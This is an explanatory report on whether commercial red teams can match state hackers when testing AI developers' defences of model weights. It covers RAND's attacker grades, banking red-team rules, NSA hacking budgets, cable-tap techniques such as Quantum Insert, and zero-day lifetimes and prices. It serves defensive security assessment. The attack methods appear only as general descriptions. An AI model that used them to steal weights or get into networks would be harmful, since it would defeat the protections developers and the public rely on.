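# Can commercial red teams match state hackers? The capability gap and what it means for testing AI lab security

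## Penetration testers, state hacking units and the scale used to compare them

Companies that build advanced AI models hire private security firms, known as penetration testers or red teams, to attack the companies' systems and report weaknesses. Banks, governments and software makers bought this service long before AI developers did. Governments also employ hackers to steal secrets from foreign networks or sabotage them. These state hackers tend to have more staff, more time, secret tools and the protection of their own country's law. This difference matters to AI developers chiefly because anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model.

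### Why anyone needs to check

Training a leading model costs far more than running a stolen one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These figures are dated, but a thief still avoids almost the whole training cost. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, can strip out the safety training added before release.

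Several developers have published policies that promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous. RAND observed that these policies often define the required security by the attacker it must stop, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Outsiders have little means of judging such a promise. A developer can list its security measures, but the list is weak evidence that they work, so the developer pays penetration testers to try to defeat them.

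If the testers get in, the developer learns of a hole in its defences. If they fail, either the defences are good or the testers were weaker than the attacker the developer promised to stop. To tell which, the developer needs to know how strong the testers were compared with that attacker.

### What a client buys

The cheapest product commercial testers sell is a penetration test, an authorised and usually short search for exploitable weaknesses in named systems. An AI developer might name its staff login page and the interface customers use to reach its models. The testers then spend a week or two looking for flaws in both, often with the defenders' knowledge, and deliver a list of faults ranked by severity.

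A red team is authorised to imitate a real attacker pursuing a goal, usually without the defenders' knowledge. The goal might be to reach the servers that hold the model weights and copy out a harmless marker file. The team can use any route the contract allows, such as exploiting a software flaw or deceiving an employee, and the exercise also tests whether anyone notices. CREST's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA* (2025) makes the same distinction between an ordinary penetration test and a covert attack on live systems. CREST accredits testing firms and has an interest in selling the more demanding product, but the distinction is uncontroversial.

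In an assumed-breach test, the client gives the tester a foothold inside the network, such as an ordinary employee's laptop and password. The tester then spends the whole engagement finding out what an intruder could do from there. This is a sensible way to imitate an attacker who would eventually get in anyway, but it doesn't test how hard getting in would be.

The fullest public description of a red-team engagement comes from banking. The European Central Bank publishes a framework called TIBER-EU, most recently in ECB (2025). An EU law, DORA, requires major financial firms to undergo red-team tests at least every three years, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details. These rules apply to financial firms rather than AI developers, but they describe a serious commercial engagement from contract to report.

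A small control team inside the client knows about the test, but the defenders do not. The control team writes a scope document, which the client's management body must approve. It names the critical functions and the systems or data that the testers must reach, called "flags". The control team then hires two separate groups, one to research likely attackers and one to attack. A launch meeting covers the rules of engagement, which are the written limits on what a tester may attack, how and when. This preparation can take six months.

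The researchers work first, for four to six weeks. They study the client as an outsider would, looking for leaked passwords, exposed software and staff who post too much about their jobs. They also profile the criminals or states most likely to attack. They use this material to write attack scenarios, and the client selects at least three. The testers then spend another two or three weeks on a plan that lists the permitted and forbidden techniques, the ethical limits on deceiving employees, and the help the testers may need during the test.

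The attack phase comes next, and the ECB requires it to last at least 12 weeks. The testers break in, move from machine to machine and try to reach the flags, reporting their progress to the control team at weekly meetings. If they run out of time at an obstacle, the control team can grant a leg-up, such as a password, a network connection or a description of the next system. The testers log each leg-up. The ECB advises against giving them a flag directly or switching off a security control as a leg-up.

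Within four weeks after the attack ends, the testers deliver a report on which routes worked, which failed and what help they received. The defenders, who have only now learned of the test, write their own account of what they noticed. The two sides replay the attack together, and the client draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses it exposed. If preparation and follow-up take as long as the ECB allows, the whole exercise lasts more than a year, including about three months for the attack.

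The teams are small. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) sets a minimum of three attackers: a manager with five years' experience in this kind of testing and two testers with two years each. Between them they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The research group can have as few as two people. The ECB expects larger teams for larger clients.

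*Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026), by Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, notes that firms consulted on the EU rules mostly thought even the minimum requirements for testers too strict, because so few providers were available. It also cites a Bank of Italy survey from May 2026 that found a shortage of skilled professionals. The paper examines whether experience from similar schemes in the UK, Hong Kong, Singapore and Canada might count towards the requirements.

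The best available price guide comes from a vendor, SureCloud, which puts most penetration tests at £10,000 to £50,000 and a threat-led red-team test at £200,000 or more. An AI developer with billions to spend could hire a larger team for longer, if it could find the people.

### Who the state hackers are

A state hacking unit is a government body, or a contractor working for one, that breaks into foreign computer systems. The best-known American example is the National Security Agency's hacking division, for years called Tailored Access Operations. Britain's military and intelligence services jointly run the National Cyber Force, which operates openly enough to fund a research network on offensive cyber operations, administered by the defence think tank RUSI (2026). Israel's Unit 8200, the signals intelligence arm of its military, gathers intelligence by intercepting communications and entering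 foreign networks. China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian intelligence service with its own hackers. Russia's Unit 74455, which security companies call Sandworm, is part of the GRU, the country's military intelligence service.

These bodies do different jobs. Unit 74455 is notorious for sabotage, including power cuts in Ukraine, and the National Cyber Force exists largely to disrupt adversaries. Stealing model weights is closer to ordinary espionage, where the attacker has to get in, stay unnoticed and carry something out.

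Some states also pay private companies or freelance groups to hack for them. *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), places these contractors in the same commercial sector as consensual security testers. So a private employer does not by itself distinguish a tester from a state hacker, and people with the same training could take either job. The difference is that the tester works with the target's consent and within limits the target has agreed to, while the state's contractor works for a government that wants the target's secrets.

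### RAND's scale

"State hacker" is too broad a term to test against, because state hacking ranges from routine intrusions to the most ambitious operations a superpower can mount. RAND tried to fix this in its 2024 report by defining five grades of attacker, called operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5). It developed them in consultation with experts. The 32 people interviewed for the report included six national-security officials and eight senior security staff from leading AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full, and the table condenses them.

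| Grade | Type of operation | People | Time | Budget, up to | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but hold access already |
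| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the state powers of OC4 |

Each row gives a rough ceiling, and the grades are points on a continuum. They describe operations, not countries. RAND estimated that the strongest states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations those states care about most. A developer that claims protection "against nation-states" could therefore mean protection against OC4 or OC5, whose budgets differ by a factor of 100. Operations at both grades involve people who recruit human sources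 and enter buildings, as well as hackers. RAND counted 38 ways to attack model weights, including bribery and armed break-in, and had experts score how feasible each one was at each grade.

The other half of the scale is a set of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers of the same-numbered grade. RAND makes more cautious claims about the higher levels. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, an SL4 system can likely thwart *most* standard state operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. RAND held in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, informally guessed in May 2025 that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving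 into SL3.

The levels come with sample lists of protective measures, and the requirements for testers rise with each level. External reviews become mandatory at SL2. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and source code. At SL4, testers also need experience in dealing with intelligence agencies, because states have capabilities that other attackers lack. SL5 adds an active search for zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. The minimum team required for a European bank test would meet few of these requirements.

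All of this rests on expert judgement, which is least reliable for state attackers. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, also has a commercial interest, since he is chief executive of Irregular, a private AI security firm, as the firm's own summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, states. Later work has nonetheless adopted the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it from weights to research ideas, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers a design for facilities at SL5.

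### Four testers and a thousand people

RAND's numbers allow a crude comparison of labour. A red team slightly above the ECB's minimum, with four testers working full time for 12 weeks, puts in 48 person-weeks, or about 11 person-months. For OC5, RAND specifies 1,000 people and "years". Assuming two years, the state operation puts in 24,000 person-months, about 2,200 times as much.

Red teams come closer to matching the lower grades. An OC3 operation, with ten criminals working for four months, takes 40 person-months, less than four times the red team's 11. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, takes 1,200 person-months, about 110 times the red team's effort. By labour alone, a regulated red-team test therefore sits between OC2 and OC3, and a wealthy client could raise it to OC3 by hiring more people for longer. If £200,000 bought exactly 11 person-months, matching the labour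 of OC4 would cost about £22 million, which a leading AI developer could afford. However, the market may not be able to supply 100 good testers for a year, given the complaints about how hard it is to find three.

But person-months are a poor measure of hacking power, and the errors run in both directions.

The ratio overstates the state's advantage because labour has diminishing returns. A thousand people cannot all work usefully on one login page, and many of them would be recruiting informants or building equipment instead. Testers also get help from their clients. A leg-up can give them in an afternoon what would otherwise take months, and a client may hand over source code that a state would have to steal. The ECB justifies this help on the grounds that an advanced attacker with more time, and without legal or moral limits, could have obtained the same information.

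In the other direction, the count leaves out work done before the operation starts, including the decades of work that an OC5 team inherits. RAND stressed that states build tools once and use them many times, so one more attack costs them far less than the tools did. Its OC4 budget of $10 million for 100 people over a year comes to $100,000 each, which would barely cover salaries, so the "vast infrastructure" in the definition must have been paid for earlier.

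Some capabilities can't be gained with any number of person-months. A four-person firm that hired another 996 people would still have no legal power to tap a telephone network.

### Four parts of the gap

A red team's ability to match a state depends on its tools, time, permission and knowledge of real attackers. These are worth considering separately because a client can do something about some of them but very little about others.

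Tools are the software and equipment used to break into a system and stay there, including zero-days (unreported flaws). Testers and criminals both make heavy use of kits that anyone can buy or download. RAND expected capable attackers to hold several zero-days in widely used software at any given time.

Time includes both hours of labour and calendar time. The ECB concedes in its framework that real attackers may have months to prepare, while hired testers have limited time and resources. Money and leg-ups narrow this part of the gap more than any other.

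Permission means what the attacker may do without being punished. A client can consent to an attack on its own network, but it cannot consent on behalf of its telephone company or authorise a tester to blackmail an engineer. The ECB says that moral, ethical and legal boundaries bind testers but not real attackers. A state unit has its own government's protection, and its targets' countries mostly cannot enforce their laws against it.

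The last part, knowledge of real attackers, matters because a red team can imitate only what it knows about. That knowledge comes from threat intelligence, which is information that companies and governments collect about attackers' identities, tools and methods. The researchers on a European bank test work from public sources, private forums and evidence of past attacks. But many of the national-security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Commercial teams therefore rely heavily on operations that were detected and disclosed when they imitate state attackers. The ECB partly allows for this, since one of the three scenarios in a test may use methods that the researchers expect but have not yet seen.

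## What official and leaked documents show about state resources and powers

Hacking agencies rarely publish their own figures, so the most detailed ones come from leaks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists thousands of classified documents, including the US intelligence budget known as the "black budget". The budget figures are old, and officials prepared them to persuade Congress to provide funding, but they remain the best public account of how a leading state hacking unit spends its money.

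### The NSA's hacking budget

*Computer Network Operations*, a chapter by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes GENIE, the project that paid for hacking by Tailored Access Operations. For fiscal 2013, the NSA requested $651.7 million, 1,231 civilian posts and 639 military posts for the project. The budget lines add up to about 1,090 posts in operations, 587 in "Deployable Tools" (the software and devices that the operators used) and about 190 in supporting infrastructure. Roughly half the money was for the tools.

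So the NSA employed about one toolmaker for every two people in operations. A four-person red team can't support anything similar, and defenders can study the off-the-shelf kits it mostly uses. The NSA also wanted an extra $5.5 million to test its implants against security software before using them. (An implant is a covert program or device left inside a target.)

The most quoted figure in the chapter is a $25.1 million increase to the NSA's tools budget, partly for covert purchases of software flaws and partly for helping tools remain on target machines. It is often mistaken for the NSA's whole budget for buying flaws, but that total is unknown. Techdirt's *Feds Waged Hundreds Of Cyberattacks On Other Countries*, summarising the Washington Post's reporting, noted that the NSA itself developed most of the flaws it used. Later leaks exposed some of those flaws.

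When GENIE could not get into a target remotely, field teams placed hardware in or near it, usually with help from other agencies. The 2013 request added 61 military posts for this kind of physical access. It also recorded the end of a one-year, $3.4 million effort to deliver tampered equipment to al-Qaeda.

US agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013), a Washington Post report that appeared in The Japan Times. The GENIE program was due to grow from 21,252 implants in 2008 to at least 85,000 in 2013. The NSA expected only 9,000 to 10,000 "active accesses" that year, of which 750 to 800 would yield something worth citing in an intelligence report. Even with 1,870 people, it apparently worked on a fraction of the machines it had entered. A state can break into a network years before it wants anything there,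 which a tester cannot do on a contract of a few months.

These numbers also allow a rough check on RAND's grades. A single OC5 operation at RAND's ceiling of $1 billion would have used up 18 months of GENIE's budget, and its 1,000 people would have been more than half of GENIE's staff. RAND's estimate of over 100 OC4 operations a year also looks high, since 100 teams of 100 would need 10,000 people. But GENIE was only one project at one agency, and operations can share tool developers. The comparison suggests that even the NSA of 2013 would have had to drop a lot of other work to mount an OC5 operation.

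### Current budgets and a cheap contractor

Published budgets have grown since then, but they contain less detail. The Pentagon requested $5.4 billion for cyberspace operations in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025). About $2.6 billion of that was for Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters, including $1.3 billion for the teams that conduct its operations. The total covers both attack and defence, and the details are in a classified annex. A newer request reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, includes $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations. Cyber Command also requested $138 million for AI in its operations, a 2,660 percent increase on the previous year, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026).

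Britain publishes no annual budget for its National Cyber Force. In 2021 the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, spoke of £5 billion for the force and its Lancashire headquarters by 2030, which averages a little over £500 million a year. That is close to GENIE's budget in cash terms, but the share that pays for hacking rather than buildings is not public.

Estimates for other countries are even less reliable. RAND cited a Chinese hacking workforce of more than 175,000, a figure implied by remarks from the FBI director, who had an interest in larger budgets. It also cited an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations.

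Better evidence about China came in February 2024, when someone posted several hundred internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on the software-sharing site GitHub. The files, which included contracts, product brochures and staff chats, portrayed a struggling business whose employees complained about low pay and whose managers chased small government contracts. In the files, researchers at the security firm SentinelOne found a price of about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. When US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees in March 2025, they alleged that the company had billed Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

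Those prices are similar to what a British company pays for an ordinary penetration test. They do not measure the full cost of an intrusion, because i-Soon sometimes stole data before it had a buyer and could sell the same access or tools more than once. Still, the leak suggests that not every state hacker has the NSA's resources. A good commercial red team could plausibly match i-Soon's skills. i-Soon's main advantages over such a team were that its own government wouldn't prosecute it for hacking foreigners and that it could keep trying new targets until it broke into one.

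### Bulk interception

Some state capabilities cannot be bought. One is bulk interception, in which an intelligence agency copies large amounts of traffic from the cables that carry the internet. Snowden's documents described a British programme, Tempora, that by 2012 had tapped more than 200 fibre-optic cables. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept the content for up to three days and the records of who had contacted whom for up to 30 days.

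This material mainly helps a hacker choose targets. Traffic records can show which addresses belong to a company's engineers, which sites they visit and when they are online. A commercial red team has to piece together similar information from social media and leaked passwords.

The taps can also help hackers break in. When an engineer's browser requests a web page, a sensor on the cable detects the request and alerts a nearby server, which sends back a counterfeit page. If the counterfeit arrives before the real page, it directs the browser to a machine that tries to exploit a flaw and install an implant. The NSA called this technique Quantum Insert.

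GCHQ used it against Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company, in an intrusion that *Der Spiegel* revealed from Snowden's documents in 2013. GCHQ's analysts identified engineers with access to important parts of the network and served them counterfeit copies of pages such as LinkedIn profiles. The intruders then moved from the engineers' computers towards the routers of a Belgacom subsidiary that carries mobile-phone data between countries. Control of those routers would let GCHQ intercept the traffic of people using their phones abroad. Belgacom found the intruders in 2013, after they had been inside for about two years and had infected more than 100 machines.

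Interception and hacking can support each other, as at Belgacom, where GCHQ used one set of taps to gain another. The GENIE budget calls this idea "shaping". An implant could send stolen data past one of the NSA's existing taps, which would collect it, so the data never had to reach a server that investigators might trace to the agency. Defenders who search for suspicious destinations would then have much less to find.

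The technique has become less effective since 2013 because most websites now encrypt their pages. A browser will reject a counterfeit page unless the attacker also has a forged certificate or intercepts an unencrypted request. Records of who connects to what are still useful.

A red team cannot tap the cables, for legal and practical reasons. It can instead run an assumed-breach test that starts from an implant on an engineer's laptop, but this doesn't show whether the client would have noticed the counterfeit page. The client would also have to think of testing this scenario.

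### Compelled help from American and British providers

States can also order companies to help them. The best-known American power is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US providers. A special court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time, so the agencies don't need a separate order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, as the anoni.net community reported in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

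The law expired on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force remain binding until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Unless Congress renews the law, the agencies would then generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

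Section 702 covers telephone companies, email services and cloud providers. In 2024 Congress added any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The Department of Justice promised in a letter (2024) to use the wider definition only for an "extremely small" number of technology companies, although the statute allows broader use.

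The government may not use section 702 to target Americans, American companies or anyone inside the United States. As written, the statute allows it to target a European AI company's account with an American cloud provider if it has a foreign-intelligence purpose, but not an American developer's account. A provider cannot hand over the content of data it cannot decrypt. China's intelligence services, the attackers American developers worry about most, cannot use section 702.

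Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the government to issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The government needs a separate authorisation to obtain anyone's data. A notice can require a company to keep a means of removing encryption it applied, and the government can serve notices on companies outside Britain.

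The only notice with a substantial public record went to Apple. Its Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys for cloud backups on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the backups. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025. In November 2026 a tribunal confirmed that the government had served Apple with a notice, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice only required Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not yet heard arguments about whether the notice is lawful.

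Apple had the money and political support to resist Britain's demand. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) records that the US director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, and that the *Financial Times* reported a new order less than two months later. It also quotes a letter from two members of Congress, who wrote that Britain had barred Apple from discussing the matter in detail with Congress. A smaller supplier might comply without its customers finding out, and an AI developer that asks its suppliers about their security can't count on a truthful answer about a secret order.

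### China's intelligence law and its flaw-reporting rule

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The law does not provide for courts to approve these requests. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends to Chinese citizens and subsidiaries abroad. In practice, China can put pressure on people and companies with staff, relatives or assets in the country, but it has no comparable leverage over an American supplier with none of these.

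A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies that make network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. It bars anyone from sharing an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. The rule encourages independent researchers to report flaws to the state but doesn't require it, and it has little effect on companies that do no business in China.

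Makers usually need more than 48 hours to fix a flaw, so the ministry holds a list of flaws that can still be exploited. In a 2023 Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced a route by which reports reach a bureau of the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably contributed to Chinese state groups' growing use of zero-days. The timing is consistent with that, although neither source identified a reported flaw that the ministry had passed to hackers.

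The Chinese state receives a steady supply of new flaws from companies that paid for the research themselves, so state budget figures don't include its cost. A tester who finds a new flaw during an engagement has only that one, and normally reports it to the maker.

### How RAND scored 38 methods of attack

RAND's 2024 report is the main attempt to use this kind of evidence to estimate how feasible it is to steal model weights. It sorts 38 attack methods into nine categories and scores each method from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for every grade of attacker. A score roughly represents the chance that one operation could use the method successfully against an average technology company with basic security. A method succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

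Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for every grade up to OC3 and above 1 for OC4 or OC5, which RAND described as likely infeasible for the weaker attackers and likely feasible for the stronger ones. "Likely feasible" is generous, since a score of 2 on a five-point scale qualifies. Several methods on the full list plainly favour states, such as having many zero-days, planting backdoors in security products and seizing a site by military force. The other 30 methods show no divide between states and criminals at this cut-off, though states may still be better at them.

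RAND developed the scores over repeated rounds of consultation, in which experts gave estimates, commented on draft scores and then argued about them in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. RAND discarded opinions that known attacks contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not do something it had already done.

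This process is reasonable for common attacks, where the experts largely agreed and could consult a long public record. As with the security levels, they disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. They also disagreed about methods outside ordinary computer security, such as bribery and physical entry. Zero-days at scale and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, were especially contentious. RAND relied on several experts' word, without public evidence, that states had used a few of the advanced methods.

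The leaked documents offer some independent support for methods on RAND's list that might otherwise sound far-fetched. GENIE had a budget for planting hardware and had paid for tampering with equipment before delivery, and Belgacom is a clear case of eavesdropping that led to a break-in. The documents establish that a leading state could do such things more than a decade ago, but they contain little evidence of how often it succeeded.

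RAND thought its scores were more likely to be too low than too high, because states probably have methods that none of its experts knew about. A low score can also understate the risk when an attacker gets many attempts. If each operation had a 10 percent chance of success, ten independent operations would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Attempts against the same defences are rarely independent, so the real figure would probably be lower. But a state can try again the next year with new tools, and a developer that commissions one test a year sees only one attempt.

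## Undisclosed software flaws: who holds them and who may use them

The new tools a state brings to its next attempt may include zero-days (unreported flaws). These matter most against well-run targets, because a company that installs updates promptly has fixed the known flaws, and an attacker can get in through its software only by using an unknown one.

### How a flaw becomes a working exploit

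A researcher looks for flaws by reading a program's code or by feeding it malformed input until it crashes. Most bugs found this way are useless to an attacker. When one looks promising, the researcher writes a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw gives control of one version of the program on one machine. A spy needs something more reliable, because the target may run a different version with different settings. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of private exploit makers, describes teams that test an exploit about 1,000 times on each combination of version and configuration. The finished exploit often comes with instructions that cover, among other things, the traces it leaves in the target's logs.

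Attackers often need more than one flaw. Modern browsers run web pages in an isolated compartment, so an attacker may need one flaw to run code inside the compartment, another to get out of it and a third to take over the operating system. Such a set is called an exploit chain, and it stops working when a software maker fixes any one of the flaws.

The owner then has to keep the exploit working. An ordinary update can remove the flaw by accident. Using the exploit also puts it at risk, because a defender who records the attack can pass the recording to the software's maker. One group told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its exploits went unused.

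### How long flaws stay secret

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they called BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the collection is a reasonable stand-in for part of a state's stockpile. It leaves out 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

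Three analysts searched public databases, mailing lists and the web to see whether anyone else had published each flaw. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, the flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY found them. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter remained unpublished for more than nine and a half years.

BASIC, a London think tank, objected that the median lifetime was shorter, at 5.07 years, and that lifetimes should be measured from when the exploit works, not from when someone finds the flaw. The first point is fair, but the second makes little difference, because BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit. A bigger problem is that a web search cannot show whether another government also holds a flaw. The data therefore show how long flaws stayed out of public view, but BUSBY may have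 been their only holder for less time.

The 22 days also exclude the time spent finding the flaw, which exploit makers generally consider the harder part. A red team that already had a flaw could build an exploit within the 12-week attack phase of a European bank test, but a team that still had to find one could not count on finishing in time.

In a typical year, outsiders found and published 5.7 percent of the flaws in BUSBY's stockpile. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates by counting how often two separate parties reported the same serious flaw to the software's maker. Its data covered more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The rate was 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android.

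The two datasets come from different kinds of researcher. Herr and colleagues counted duplicates among people who reported what they found and often used similar tools on the same popular open-source products. BUSBY's researchers looked for flaws useful for break-ins and meant to keep them secret. About 60 percent of their finds were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues criticised RAND's sample as small and closed to outside checking, but also warned that their own rates might not apply to the flaws intelligence agencies hold.

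The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Ablon and Bogart estimate lifetimes by assuming that flaws become public at a constant rate. An average life of 6.9 years then implies that 13 or 14 percent become public each year, more than twice their headline figure of 5.7 percent. One likely reason is that the headline figure is a median of yearly rates that varied widely.

For an AI developer, the exact rate hardly matters. Suppose a state holds three flaws in the software that guards the developer's network, and each has a 21.9 percent chance of discovery within a year, independently of the others. The chance that the state loses all three is about 1 percent. A red team that finds a zero-day in the same software has most likely found a different one, and fixing it leaves the state's way in open. (All these rates predate the use of AI to find flaws, which could raise them.)

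### Who used zero-days in 2025

Google publishes a yearly count of the zero-days that attackers exploited before a fix came out. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 90 for 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. Google identified a confirmed or probable attacker for 42 of them. Commercial spyware vendors accounted for 18, state espionage groups for 15 and financially motivated criminals for nine (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, 2026). If only firm attributions count, the vendors' total falls to 15 and the states' to 12 (Computer Weekly, *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*, 2026).

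This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to state groups. But most of the vendors Google tracks, which sell tools for breaking into phones, "primarily sell to nation-states", Google security engineer Clement Lecigne told The Record. If every vendor's exploits went to a government, states would be behind 33 of the 42. Google also found several spyware vendors and suspected state groups using the same iPhone exploit chain, according to a passage quoted in *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, a post on Apple's developer forum.

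The spyware vendors concentrated on phones and browsers. State groups preferred edge devices and security appliances, such as the firewalls and remote-access gateways between a company's network and the internet. Just over half of the zero-days Google attributed to state groups were in these products, which are also an obvious way into an AI developer's network.

Most edge devices lack the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, so Charrier and colleagues thought their count of 14 zero-days in these devices was probably too low. The whole dataset has the same problem because it covers only attacks that someone noticed.

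### What exploits cost

Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, often to governments. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers $5 million to $7 million for a chain that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner, according to TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026). A chain that attacks the Chrome browser after one click is worth $2 million to $3 million. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* reports that the broker Zerodium was offering up to $1 million for iPhone tools in 2015, and that a start-up later offered $20 million for a tool that could hack any smartphone.

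These are advertised prices, and outsiders rarely learn what buyers paid. SecurityWeek reported that Sergey Zelenyuk, who runs the Russian broker Operation Zero, suggested his rivals were probably offering more than their public lists showed. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) separates advertised prices from better-documented payments, such as the $900,000 that the security firm Azimuth reportedly received for unlocking an iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting.

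Some of the most useful exploits for entering a company are also among the cheapest. According to TrendAI, flaws in edge devices such as firewalls are much cheaper than exploit chains for phones. One forum seller asked $30,000 for an exploit against the software in Fortinet's firewalls.

A steady supply of exploits costs far more than a single purchase, because exploits stop working as software makers fix the flaws. Another RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* (Tierney, Wilson and colleagues), modelled the cost of keeping at least five cyber weapons working at all times. Its main estimate was $125 million to $375 million over five years. The study assumed that an exploit cost between $0.6 million and $1.9 million, a range taken from Zerodium's price list, so the uncertainty in advertised prices carries over to the estimate.

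Tierney and colleagues also found that flaws in business network infrastructure stayed usable for an average of 1,115 days, compared with 126 for desktop software. The network figure is based on only ten flaws. Both averages are much shorter than BUSBY's 6.9 years, partly because most of the sample consisted of flaws that attackers had already been caught using. The researchers also counted from the last major software update before discovery, although some flaws were probably older.

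Even the low estimate of $25 million a year would be a large expense for a testing firm, though the NSA's GENIE project could have covered it easily.

### What the Shadow Brokers leaked

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that had belonged to the NSA. The first batch included exploits for firewalls made by Cisco and other companies. The files dated from 2013 or earlier, but Cisco still didn't know about one of the flaws, so the exploit for it had stayed secret for about three years.

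In April 2017 the group released a set of Windows exploits. The best known, EternalBlue, attacked the Windows file-sharing system and could take over a machine across a network without any action by the user. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers.

Herr and colleagues noted that, of five serious flaws in the leak, outsiders had previously found and fixed only one. That would give a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, but they advised scepticism because nobody outside the government knows how much of the NSA's stockpile leaked. The leak does show that the NSA had working exploits for the firewalls and operating systems that large companies relied on.

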